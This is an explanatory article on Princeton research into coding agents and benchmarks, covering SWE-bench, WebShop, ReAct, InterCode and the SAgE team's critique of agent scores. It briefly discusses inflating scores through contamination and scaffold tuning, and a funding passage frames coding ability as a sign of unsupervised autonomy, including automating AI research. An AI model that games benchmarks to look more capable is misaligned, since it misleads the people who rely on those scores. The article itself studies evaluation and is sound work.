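# Princeton research on coding agents and how to evaluate them

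## Coding agents, benchmarks and the two Princeton groups

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a program's files, edits them, runs the program and continues until it treats the job as done. It is built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text and code to continue the text it receives. Researchers and companies compare coding agents mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

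Two groups at Princeton University have done much to shape that comparison. The group around the computer scientist Karthik Narasimhan built some of the early language-model agents and then SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI system can fix real software bugs. A team at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) has mostly studied what agent scores leave out, how developers can inflate them, and whether others can reproduce them. That team also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents by accuracy and cost.

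### One bug, from report to repair

Suppose a small Python library has a function, `format_size`, that turns a number of bytes into readable text. The library's code is kept in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. A user notices that the function turns 1,024 bytes into "1024.0 B" instead of "1.0 KB", and opens an issue, a post on the repository's public page that describes a fault or asks for a feature. Ordinarily a volunteer would then write a fix and submit it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review before accepting. The project also has unit tests, short programs that each call one piece of the code with a known input and check the output.

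This time an agent gets the issue. It starts by searching the repository for `format_size`. The model produces only text, so it writes a search command, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The search finds one file, which the model opens the same way. The file contains a loop that divides the number by 1,024 and moves up one unit, from bytes to kilobytes to megabytes to gigabytes, as long as the number is greater than 1,024. The loop therefore never starts when the number is exactly 1,024.

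The model changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" and runs the unit tests. A test that used to pass now fails. Before the edit, the code printed 1,024 gigabytes as "1024.0 GB". Now the loop runs one more time and crashes because there is no unit above gigabytes. With the error message in its input, the model adds a condition that stops the loop at the last unit. It reruns the tests, which all pass, and submits the change.

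An agent is a language model in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, gets the result and chooses what to do next. The loop let the agent fix its code after the failed test, whereas a model that had to answer in one go would have submitted the version that crashes.

Definitions of "agent" vary. In older AI usage, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. On their reading of existing definitions, a system is more "agentic" the more complex its environment is and the less instruction it gets on how to reach its goal. It also counts as more agentic if it takes requests in plain language and needs little supervision, or if the model decides the order of the steps. The bug-fixer above is highly agentic by that last criterion, but its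 environment, one small library with a good set of tests, is very simple.

A scaffold consists of the prompts (the standing written instructions), tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. It determines, for example, how many lines a search returns and whether a broken edit produces an error message. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent and may well score differently. Scaffolds can be simple. In July 2025 the team behind SWE-bench released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of 100 lines of Python, and reported that it solved 65% of the tasks in a 500-task version of the benchmark. The team's leaderboard now compares all models in that scaffold by default, so that differences in score come from the models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, also liked that these results were not self-reported by the AI companies.

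A rollout is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the first search to the submission. The code-review company Sonar (2026) reported that its own agent averaged 10.5 minutes and $1.26 per issue. The makers of SWE-agent, an earlier Princeton scaffold, capped each run at $4, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate buys hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Rollouts use so many tokens because the model typically rereads the growing record of its own work at every step. A model's output is also partly random. A second rollout on the `format_size` bug might take another path, skip the tests and submit the version that crashes, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

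### From one bug to a score

Comparing agents requires repeating this over hundreds of tasks under the same conditions. An evaluation harness is the software that does this. It gives an agent its tasks, runs it in a controlled environment and scores the result. For the `format_size` bug, the harness would set up the repository as it was before the human repair, give the agent the text of the issue, collect the agent's change and run tests on it. Some of these would be tests that the project's developers wrote for the repair and that the agent never saw, because an agent can pass every test it can see and still have misunderstood the issue.

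A good deal goes wrong in setting up the environment. The Centre for Software Excellence, which builds such environments, points out that every repository needs its own version of the programming language, its own installer and its own system libraries, and that the requirements can change from one saved version of a repository to the next. If one detail is wrong, the tests fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's change, and the final percentage does not distinguish this from a failure to fix the bug. A harness also has to accept agents that different people built in different ways. *About HAL*, the CITP team's account of its leaderboard, describes a harness that requires no changes to an agent's code and records how many tokens each run used and what the agent did.

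SWE-bench is the central benchmark in this research. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2024) assembled its 2,294 tasks from real issues and pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories, and the best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. The score, called the resolve rate, is the share of tasks in which the submitted change passes all the required tests. It depends on the model, the scaffold and the set of tasks, but people who quote it often mention only the model. In February 2026 Sonar announced that the same agent had scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version, and 52.62% on the full benchmark.

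Scores can also mislead because of contamination, which is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally. The human fix for `format_size`, for example, is on the public internet, and AI companies train models on public code. A model trained on the fix may reproduce it from memory even if it could not have worked it out.

Tuning is a separate problem that can occur even when no tasks have leaked into the training data. A developer runs an agent on the public tasks, changes the scaffold, runs it again and keeps whatever raised the score. After fifty rounds, the agent may do much better on those tasks but no better on others. The standard defence is a held-out set of tasks that the benchmark's makers keep from developers. Kapoor and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets and some had none.

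When a benchmark is made from real repairs, a held-out set prevents tuning because its makers can keep secret which repairs they chose. But the repairs are still public on GitHub, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Avoiding this requires tasks more recent than the model's training data or tasks from code that was never public.

### Narasimhan's group and SAgE

Narasimhan finished his doctorate at MIT in 2017, spent a year at OpenAI, where he contributed to the first GPT language model, and joined Princeton in 2018, according to Princeton University's *Karthik Narasimhan*. His laboratory is part of Princeton NLP, the university's natural language processing group. Some of its members also belong to Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), a university initiative on large language models. On his own site, Narasimhan lists agents and benchmarks going back well before SWE-bench,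 including WebShop (2022), ReAct (2022) and InterCode (2023).

SWE-bench has seven authors. Carlos Jimenez, a doctoral student of Narasimhan's, and John Yang, then a master's student of his, are its joint lead authors. Shunyu Yao, another of his doctoral students, had already led the work on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions. Ofir Press was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton. Alexander Wettig, a doctoral student of Danqi Chen's, was also at Princeton and affiliated with PLI. Kexin Pei, at the University of Chicago, was the only author from outside Princeton.

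Yao has since gone to OpenAI and then to the Chinese internet company Tencent. Tencent made him chief AI scientist at the age of 28 and put him in charge of its language-model and AI-infrastructure departments, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026). He still held the post in November 2026, when Tencent's model team said in a question-and-answer session that it would train its next model without deliberately chasing leaderboards, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks*. Yang is now a doctoral student at Stanford under Ludwig Schmidt and Diyi Yang. Jimenez has finished his doctorate and works as an AI researcher. Narasimhan was head of research at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, from 2023 to 2025.

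The later benchmarks and tools reflect these moves, and several are only loosely "Princeton's". OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on SWE-bench Verified. Princeton RSE's *NeurIPS spotlight* describes two projects that Princeton researchers share with Yang and his Stanford advisers. SWE-smith creates training tasks by breaking working code, and CodeClash is a benchmark that gives models a goal to pursue instead of a single defined repair. In July 2026 the data company Snorkel AI (2026) released Senior SWE-Bench with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its tasks are long and their instructions are deliberately incomplete, as a senior engineer's often are.

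The CITP team is now called SAgE, for Science of Agent Evaluation. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science and the director of CITP, leads it. Two of his doctoral students, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl, were joint first authors of *AI Agents That Matter*, the critique from which much of the team's later work follows. Kapoor and Narayanan had long been thinking about how to measure whether an agent is dependable, according to *New Paper*, which they wrote with Stephan Rabanser. Rabanser, whose doctorate was on closely related questions, joined the team as a postdoctoral researcher in the fall of 2025. According to Princeton University's *Bio* of Kapoor, he has completed his doctorate and is a founder of STABL, a non-profit that works on how society can adapt to advanced AI. Kapoor says he will join the School of Information at Berkeley in the fall of 2027. SAgE also has many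 outside collaborators, including Percy Liang at Stanford and Dawn Song at Berkeley.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a well-known view of AI that affects how people read their measurements. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, but expects it to spread through the economy much as electricity did. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) stands by that framework unless some break occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He also complains that the public takes rising benchmark scores to mean that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. A team with this outlook has a motive to look for gaps between scores and usefulness, which is a reason to check its methods but not to discount its numbers. The SWE-bench team has the opposite motive, because its benchmark becomes more important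 if its scores matter.

The two groups overlap more in their funding than in their people. SAgE is funded by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes, including PLI. OpenAI and Google give it free credits to run their models. The SWE-bench team thanks Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), Amazon's cloud business AWS, the computing company Modal, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences lists Karthik Narasimhan under its programme on trustworthy AI. Both groups accept help from companies whose models they score.

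Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records one of these grants, $1,045,620 for a project under Narasimhan to test agents on software engineering, and files it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The reasoning is that coding ability is a sign of how much an AI system could do unsupervised. A system that can take a vague complaint, find its way through unfamiliar code, notice its own mistakes and finish the job could perhaps do other long jobs on a computer alone, including parts of the research that produces the next AI systems. Jimenez and colleagues presented progress on their benchmark as a step towards more "autonomous" models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, covers research automation and model autonomy, as Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* notes,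 and coding scores are among the evidence people use on such questions. The weak point in this reasoning is the step from a test to unsupervised work. The `format_size` bug came with a clear description and with tests that settled whether the repair was good. Much real work has neither, and wrong answers there do damage beyond a lower score. SAgE has taken that concern to government. Princeton CITP's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to an official request for information on the security of AI agents, offered measurements of how reliably 14 models behave, from more than 500 benchmark runs.

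## WebShop, ReAct and InterCode: language agents before SWE-bench

Before SWE-bench, Narasimhan's group worked on agents that shopped, looked things up and wrote short pieces of code. Yao and Narasimhan took part in all three projects below, and Yang in two. The models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between methods have lasted better.

### WebShop: a simulated shop with automatic scoring

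An agent that learns by trial and error needs thousands of attempts, and on the real web a person usually has to judge each one. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a simulated online shop in which a program does the judging. They copied 1.18 million product listings from Amazon and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. Each worker saw one product and wrote a request that should lead an automatic shopping assistant to it.

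The agent reads each page as simplified text. On the search page it types a query. Everywhere else it clicks on something, such as a product, a size or colour, the description, or the "Buy" button, which ends the run. The program then compares the purchase with the request:

$$r = t \times \frac{m_a + m_o + p}{n_a + n_o + 1}$$

Here $n_a$ and $n_o$ are the numbers of attributes and options in the request, and $m_a$ and $m_o$ are how many of them the purchase matches. The price term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $t$ lowers the score if the agent buys the wrong kind of product, for example butter instead of plant-based meat.

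In one WebShop task, the agent must buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under $90. The score has a denominator of 4 because the task has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys red waterproof sneakers with hard soles for $70 meets only the waterproof and price requirements, so it gets 2/4, or 0.5. Only a score of 1 counts as a success, and any product that meets every requirement earns it.

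The team built the attribute list from common two-word phrases in the listings, and the agent never sees which attributes a product has. A suitable product could therefore lose points because its listing described a feature in different words.

The simplest agent pasted the whole instruction into the search box, bought the first result, and succeeded 9.6% of the time. An agent trained to imitate 1,012 recorded human shopping sessions reached 29.1%. Further training by trial and error, with $r$ as the reward, raised its average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100 but lowered its success rate slightly, to 28.7%. Its runs became about half as long, and it chose the right options less often. The average score could still rise because $r$ gives partial credit to a purchase with a wrong option, such as the wrong size.

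Expert humans, the best seven of 13 trained workers, succeeded 59.6% of the time. The team also wrote a program that had access to the hidden scoring and tried every product and option in the search results. When it searched with the unmodified instruction, it succeeded 85.4% of the time. So the search results usually contained a suitable product, and the agents' main weakness was choosing from them.

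The team then ran its agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, without further training, and scored 100 purchases on each by hand. The imitation agent succeeded 27% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, compared with 19% and 7% for the agent that bought the first result. With 100 purchases, the Amazon gap could easily be due to chance. The eBay gap is more convincing, and eBay is the harder test because the training listings came from Amazon. People succeeded 65% of the time on Amazon and 40% on eBay, but they averaged more than 13 minutes per purchase, while the trained agents took under eight seconds on Amazon.

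WebShop's main legacy for SWE-bench was automatically checking the end result, however the agent reached it. SWE-bench replaced WebShop's hand-made scoring formula with tests that a project's developers had written.

### ReAct: thoughts between actions

WebShop's agents needed special training. ReAct, which Yao worked on next during an internship at Google, got better results in the same shop with a general language model and a single worked example.

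*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two earlier approaches. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, but cannot look anything up. In the other, the model chose actions, usually without any written reasoning. A ReAct model writes a thought, then an action, gets back the result, called the observation, and starts again with a new thought.

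An agent normally picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges the set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language, and a thought is an action from $L$. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and produces no observation. It only extends the context from $c_t$ to $(c_t, \text{thought})$, which the model then uses to choose its next step. The main experiments used Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model without further training. The prompt contained one to six examples of thoughts and actions written by a person.

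One WebShop instruction asks for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. A version of the agent without thoughts searches, clicks the first result, strawberry banana crisps at $85, and buys it, scoring 0.125. The ReAct agent gets the same three products from the same search. It writes that the first is the wrong flavour, the second is fruit snacks and the third, some banana crisps, is worth checking. It opens the third and writes that the item comes in apple cinnamon and in a pack of six and "seems good to buy". It then selects apple cinnamon and the pack of sixteen and buys, for a full score of 1. The agent chose a pack of sixteen after writing about a pack of six, so even in this showcase example its reasoning does not fully explain what it did.

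The team also tested ReAct on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, on FEVER, whose claims a model must check against Wikipedia, and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. All figures are percentages:

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match) | FEVER (accuracy) | ALFWorld (success) | WebShop (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
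| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best mix of ReAct and repeated reasoning | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. Across all six, ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best prompt for acting alone. In one game, the agent without thoughts found a knife, tried to clean it before walking to the sink, and then kept repeating the same few commands. Thoughts helped most in long tasks like this, where an agent has to keep track of what it has done. They added only about two points on the Wikipedia tasks.

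On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than both reasoning alone and answering directly. The team read 200 runs, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and the agent often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately crude and returned only the first five sentences of a page. The two methods failed in different ways, so they worked well together. The best HotpotQA result came from running ReAct first and, if it found no answer within seven steps, taking a majority vote over 21 chains of reasoning.

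Some correct answers also rested on mistakes, and a score based only on the final answer counts them as successes. Asked which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time, the ReAct agent read about the San Marco district of Venice, failed to find the second game, recalled a 2013 film called About Time and gave the right answer. In the sample, 6% of the correct ReAct answers relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% of the correct answers from reasoning alone.

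### InterCode: running the code and reading the result

Code suits the ReAct loop because a computer can run it and return an exact error message with very little compute. Yet most coding benchmarks in 2023 tested models on a single finished answer. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned existing benchmarks of this kind into interactive tasks, in which the agent's action is a piece of code and the observation is the result of running it.

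Each task runs in a Docker container, an isolated software environment that anyone can recreate from a short file of instructions. An agent can delete every file in the container without harming the computer outside it. Containers also let every agent start from the same state.

InterCode has 200 tasks in Bash (the command language of Linux systems), 1,034 in SQL (a database language) and 117 in Python. The Bash scorer compares the agent's file changes and the output of its last command with those of a reference solution. The SQL score depends on how much the returned records overlap with the correct ones, with a penalty for the wrong order. The Python score is the share of unit tests that pass. Yang and colleagues also sketched an environment for capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent looks for a hidden string by breaking into a program or decoding a file. They give its size as 100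 tasks in one place and four in another.

The main experiments covered Bash and SQL. On SQL, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the tasks in one attempt and 73.7% with up to ten turns. On Bash, its score rose from 34.0% to 48.5%. These gains overstate what feedback alone can do. In the ten-turn setting, each run continued until the answer got full marks or the turns ran out, so the model never had to decide whether its answer was right. Such perfect scoring is rarely available in real use, because a user who could provide it would seldom need the agent. The single-attempt SQL score was also low partly because the model did not get a full description of the tables. The team found that interaction still helped a great deal when they supplied one.

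The ReAct version had to decide when to stop. With the weaker GPT-3.5 model, it solved 58.7% of the SQL tasks, compared with 47.3% for simple retrying, and 7% of its commands were invalid, compared with 46% for retrying. On Bash, it solved 20.5%, while simple retrying solved 46.5% and a single attempt solved 34.5%. The help retrying received with stopping may explain part of its lead over ReAct, but it cannot explain why ReAct did worse than a single attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that planning in separate steps helps on Bash tasks, while exploring helps on SQL tasks. But a method that prompted the model to plan first solved only 28.0% of the Bash tasks, also fewer than a single attempt.

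Agents' success rates on InterCode levelled off after several turns, as they repeated earlier commands or lost track of useful results. SWE-bench also evaluated code by running it, but its tasks involved whole repositories instead of single commands and queries.

### Whether the written reasoning causes the gains

ReAct may succeed on ALFWorld because the thoughts help the model choose actions, or because the worked examples in the prompt are close enough to the task for the model to copy. To find out, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed one part of the prompt at a time in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*.

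Verma and colleagues first moved all the thoughts in the examples to the beginning, so that thinking and acting no longer alternated. The success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 27.6% to 46.6%, and two other OpenAI models also improved. Next they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 30%. But when both examples showed a different kind of chore from the one in the test, all four models fell below 7%. They conclude that the results depend on how similar the examples are to the test task, and that the content of the thoughts hardly matters.

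The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is strong, but one result conflicts with the second half. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30% with the meaningless phrase, a large drop even for a sample of 60 games. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Yao, Zhao and colleagues had reported 78.4% on ALFWorld for an older GPT-3 model with their best prompt, so the prompt's format may have worked poorly for the newer models.

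A more direct test is to change the reasoning and keep the task the same. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to deal with files that were either locked or unlocked. When Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote its own reasoning, it moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 cases and never moved a locked one. When it was given the locked version with reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 cases. The written reasoning drove the action, even when it contradicted the facts in the agent's own record. This makes the reasoning useful for monitoring an agent, but it also means one wrong thought can lead to a wrong action.

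Whether thoughts improve results depends on the task. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing an agent's thinking scratchpad lowered its score on abstract puzzles from 57.5% to 51.75% but cut the cost by 32%. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) found that ReAct-style thoughts made a small agent seven times slower at clicking through simple web pages and lowered its success rate by 4 points. Many of the thoughts in the agent's training data were explanations another model wrote after seeing the correct action, so they may have taught it little about choosing one. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that, within one set of tests, thinking before each action improved planning overall but could interfere with basic movements.

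How often an agent thinks also matters. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a model play Crafter, a game like Minecraft, and search through a partly hidden network. The model did best when it made a new plan every few steps. When it planned at every step, it did worse, and in the network it doubled back more often, apparently because it kept changing its plan. Paglieri and colleagues present this as a flaw in ReAct, which they describe as planning before every action. That description fits ReAct on HotpotQA and FEVER, but on ALFWorld and WebShop, where ReAct gained most, its prompts used only occasional thoughts and let the model decide when to think.

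### The ReAct loop in current agents

Language agents are still built around a cycle of model output, action and observation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, calls ReAct the dominant way of prompting agents that use tools. Newer systems often keep the cycle but change the notation. The execution agent in *ToolSelf* (2026), for instance, uses separate tags for its thinking, tool calls and tool responses. ReAct also remains a standard baseline for new designs, and *DeReAct* (2026) uses it as the baseline on SWE-bench Verified.

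Within a cycle, the thought comes before the action because a language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what came before it. A thought can therefore influence an action only if the model writes the thought first, as *GPTNT* (2026) points out, and a thought written afterwards can only justify the action.

The biggest change is in the source of the model's reasoning. In 2022 the model copied a style of thinking from examples in its prompt. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so the examples matter less. In March 2025, Anthropic published *The "think" tool*, which recommended giving its Claude model a tool used only for thinking in the middle of a task. With that tool and a tuned prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, rose from 0.370 to 0.570. By December,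 Anthropic had updated the post to recommend the model's built-in reasoning instead in most cases.

Some scaffolds still make the model think before it acts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a separate thinking phase before each action. Its developers added the phase because they found that models with tools available tend to act too quickly. Other researchers have changed how agents act rather than how they think. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) traces this work from ReAct to CodeAct, whose agents act by writing Python programs, and to SWE-agent, whose designers reworked the commands and feedback that a model gets when it edits code.

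## SWE-bench: testing models on real GitHub issues

In 2023 the usual test of a model's coding ability was HumanEval, a set of short exercises from OpenAI. Each exercise gives the name and description of one Python function, and the model writes the body, often in a few lines. The model never has to search for anything because the exercise contains all it needs. Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were much harder to solve but still easy to check. Open-source projects had thousands of them on record, because people had reported faults and others had repaired them, and many of the repairs came with tests.

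Like SWE-bench, a few earlier benchmarks used whole repositories. RepoBench drew on more than 10,000 but did not run the model's code to score it (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, *SWE-bench Multimodal*, 2024), whereas SWE-bench runs the changed code.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The team chose 12 projects from a list of the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023. They include Django for building websites, SymPy for algebra and Matplotlib for charts. Together the 12 had 93,139 pull requests.

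A script then kept the pull requests that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that edited at least one test file. It identified the issues by phrases such as "fixes #24" and the test files by words such as "test" in their paths. This left 11,407 candidates.

For the last filter, the team installed each candidate's project as it was before the repair, added the new tests and ran them. They then applied the rest of the pull request and ran the same tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped candidates that would not install, and those whose tests called a function or class that the repair introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

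| Project | Pull requests | Resolved an issue and changed tests | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| Seven others | 27,662 | 3,759 | 458 |
| All 12 | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Django and SymPy supply more than half of the tasks, while the web framework Flask supplies 11. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how a model performs on those two projects and very little on how it performs on some of the others.

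Most of this process was automatic, but the team built a software environment by hand for each release of each project, working from its documentation.

The script split each surviving pull request into its test changes and the gold patch, which is the rest of the human-written code change that fixed the issue. The model gets neither part. The issue text it receives includes only comments posted before work on the fix began, since later ones might have given away the solution.

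In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the repository has almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. The gold patch usually changes about 15 lines in a single function. The average is 32.8 lines because a few patches are much larger, with the largest changing 5,888 lines.

### The scoring rule

Each task $i$ has two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests, $F_i$, failed before the human repair and passed after it. They check whether the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests, $P_i$, passed both before and after, and they check that the change has not broken something else. With $N$ tasks,

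$$\text{resolve rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes}\right]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The harness adds the project's new tests to the original repository and then applies the model's patch. If the patch is slightly malformed, for example because its line numbers are wrong, the harness tries to correct it. A patch scores zero if it still cannot be applied or if it makes the test program crash. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure. Tests that failed both before and after the human-written fix do not count.

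Unlike WebShop, SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as an empty one. This is harsh but sensible, because a repair that breaks a working feature may be worse than no repair. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches by Claude 2 by which tests they passed. Of these, 136 passed every fail-to-pass test, but 26 of those broke something that used to work. Without the tests that check existing features, Claude 2 would have had almost a quarter more successes.

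This protection is incomplete, though, because the harness runs only the test files that the human contributor edited. A patch can break code that those files don't test and still count as a success.

### One task from issue to verdict

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, can read tables in a plain-text format called QDP ("Quick and Dandy Plot"). According to Astropy's *QDP*, such a file can begin with commands like `READ SERR 3`, which describe the measurement errors in the table, and the word `NO` marks a missing value.

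One user's two-line file began with `read serr 1 2`, in lower case, and Astropy stopped with an error because it did not recognise the line. The user pointed out in the issue that the original QDP program accepts commands in either case, and said that Astropy should not require capitals because people often write these files by hand.

The gold patch changes two lines in one file. Astropy recognises commands by comparing each line with a pattern, and the first change makes that comparison ignore case. The second change does the same for `NO`, which marks a missing value, by converting each entry to capitals before comparing. The user had written only about commands, but with the first change alone, Astropy would have accepted a line containing a lower-case `no` and then tried to read `no` as a number.

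Claude 2 received the issue and the file that needed editing. It found the pattern for commands and changed it from upper case to lower case, from `READ [TS]ERR` to `read [ts]err`. With this change, Astropy would accept the user's file but reject all the files that used to work.

This task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and broke existing tests, so the verdict was "not resolved". A programmer who ran the existing tests would have caught the mistake in seconds, but Claude 2 could not run them because the first SWE-bench experiments did not use agents.

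### The first results

In those experiments, each model received one long input and wrote one patch, without being able to open other files, run tests or try again. Since the repositories were far longer than the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), a search program chose which files to include. It ranked them with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It then added the highest-ranked files until it reached a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens.

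BM25 often chose badly. With the 27,000-token limit, it missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. The team therefore tried two easier versions as well. In the "oracle" version, the model got exactly the files that the gold patch had edited. In the "collapsed" version, it got only the edited lines of those files and 15 lines on either side. All figures are resolve rates in percent:

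| Model | BM25 | Oracle | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96 | 4.80 | 5.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 1.74 | 3.40 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70 | 3.97 | – |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70 | 3.01 | – |

GPT-4's first two figures come from a random quarter of the benchmark, 574 tasks, because the team could not afford more. Its 1.74% amounts to ten repairs. Claude 2 scored 4.01% on the same tasks when given the right files, so the smaller sample does not explain Claude 2's lead. GPT-4's shorter context window may explain part of the gap, since it could fit the right files in 84% of the tasks, compared with 96% for Claude 2.

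The low scores must have come mostly from the difficulty of writing a correct repair in one attempt, without running anything, and less from the search program. Giving Claude 2 the right files more than doubled its score, but it still failed on 95% of the tasks. Even when the input pointed to almost the exact lines, it failed on 94%.

Part of the difficulty was producing a usable patch, because patch files have a strict format. When given the right files, Claude 2 still failed to produce a patch that the harness could apply on 37% of tasks. When the team asked for complete rewritten files instead, its score fell from 4.8% to 2.2%, so the format alone does not explain the failures.

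Longer inputs also lowered scores. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of needed files in the input from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The longer inputs contained much more irrelevant code, which the models struggled to tell apart from the code they needed. This is a good reason to let a model look for files itself, a few at a time.

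The models made small repairs and rarely edited more than one file. Claude 2's usable patches added 4.2 lines on average, while the human repairs for the same tasks added 12.0. Short repairs aren't necessarily bad, but when Jimenez and colleagues read a sample of patches, they found that the models tended to fix the exact case in the issue, while the human contributors often fixed related problems too. The lower-case `no` in Astropy is an example.

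The team made the two SWE-Llama models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's CodeLlama, the only open model at the time that could take in such long inputs. CodeLlama itself tended to answer with placeholder text or unrelated code, so the team trained it on issues and repairs from 37 other Python projects. They collected 19,000 examples but had to drop the longest, which left about 10,000. In the oracle version, the larger SWE-Llama came close to Claude 2, solving 91 tasks to Claude 2's 110. The two models had different strengths, and Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved.

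With BM25, the larger SWE-Llama model dropped to 0.70%. In its training examples, every file in the input needed a change, so it had learned to edit every file it received. BM25 gave it mostly files that needed no change.

Later systems have scored much higher. The group's first agent, SWE-agent, reached 12.47% in the spring of 2024, according to SWE-bench. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, as R&D World (2026) reported. That score is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.96%, because both the tasks and the way of running the model had changed, but the gap would remain large after any correction for those changes.

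### What a passing patch can still lack

A maintainer who reviews a pull request does more than run the tests. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported a crash when the input data consisted of true/false values. Claude 2 wrote a new function to convert them to numbers and passed every test. But scikit-learn already had a function that checked the data at that point, with an option for this conversion, and the human contributor switched it on. Projects that accept many patches like Claude 2's gradually accumulate duplicate code.

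Jimenez and colleagues also tried to measure quality automatically. One of their examples comes from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, where users got a misleading error message if they mistyped a proxy address. Claude 2's successful patch was six lines long, compared with eleven for the human one. However, it added new branches to a widely used part of the code and raised its cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through it, from 3 to 5. The human contributor put the check in a simpler function, where complexity rose from 2 to 3. Neither measure affects the SWE-bench score.

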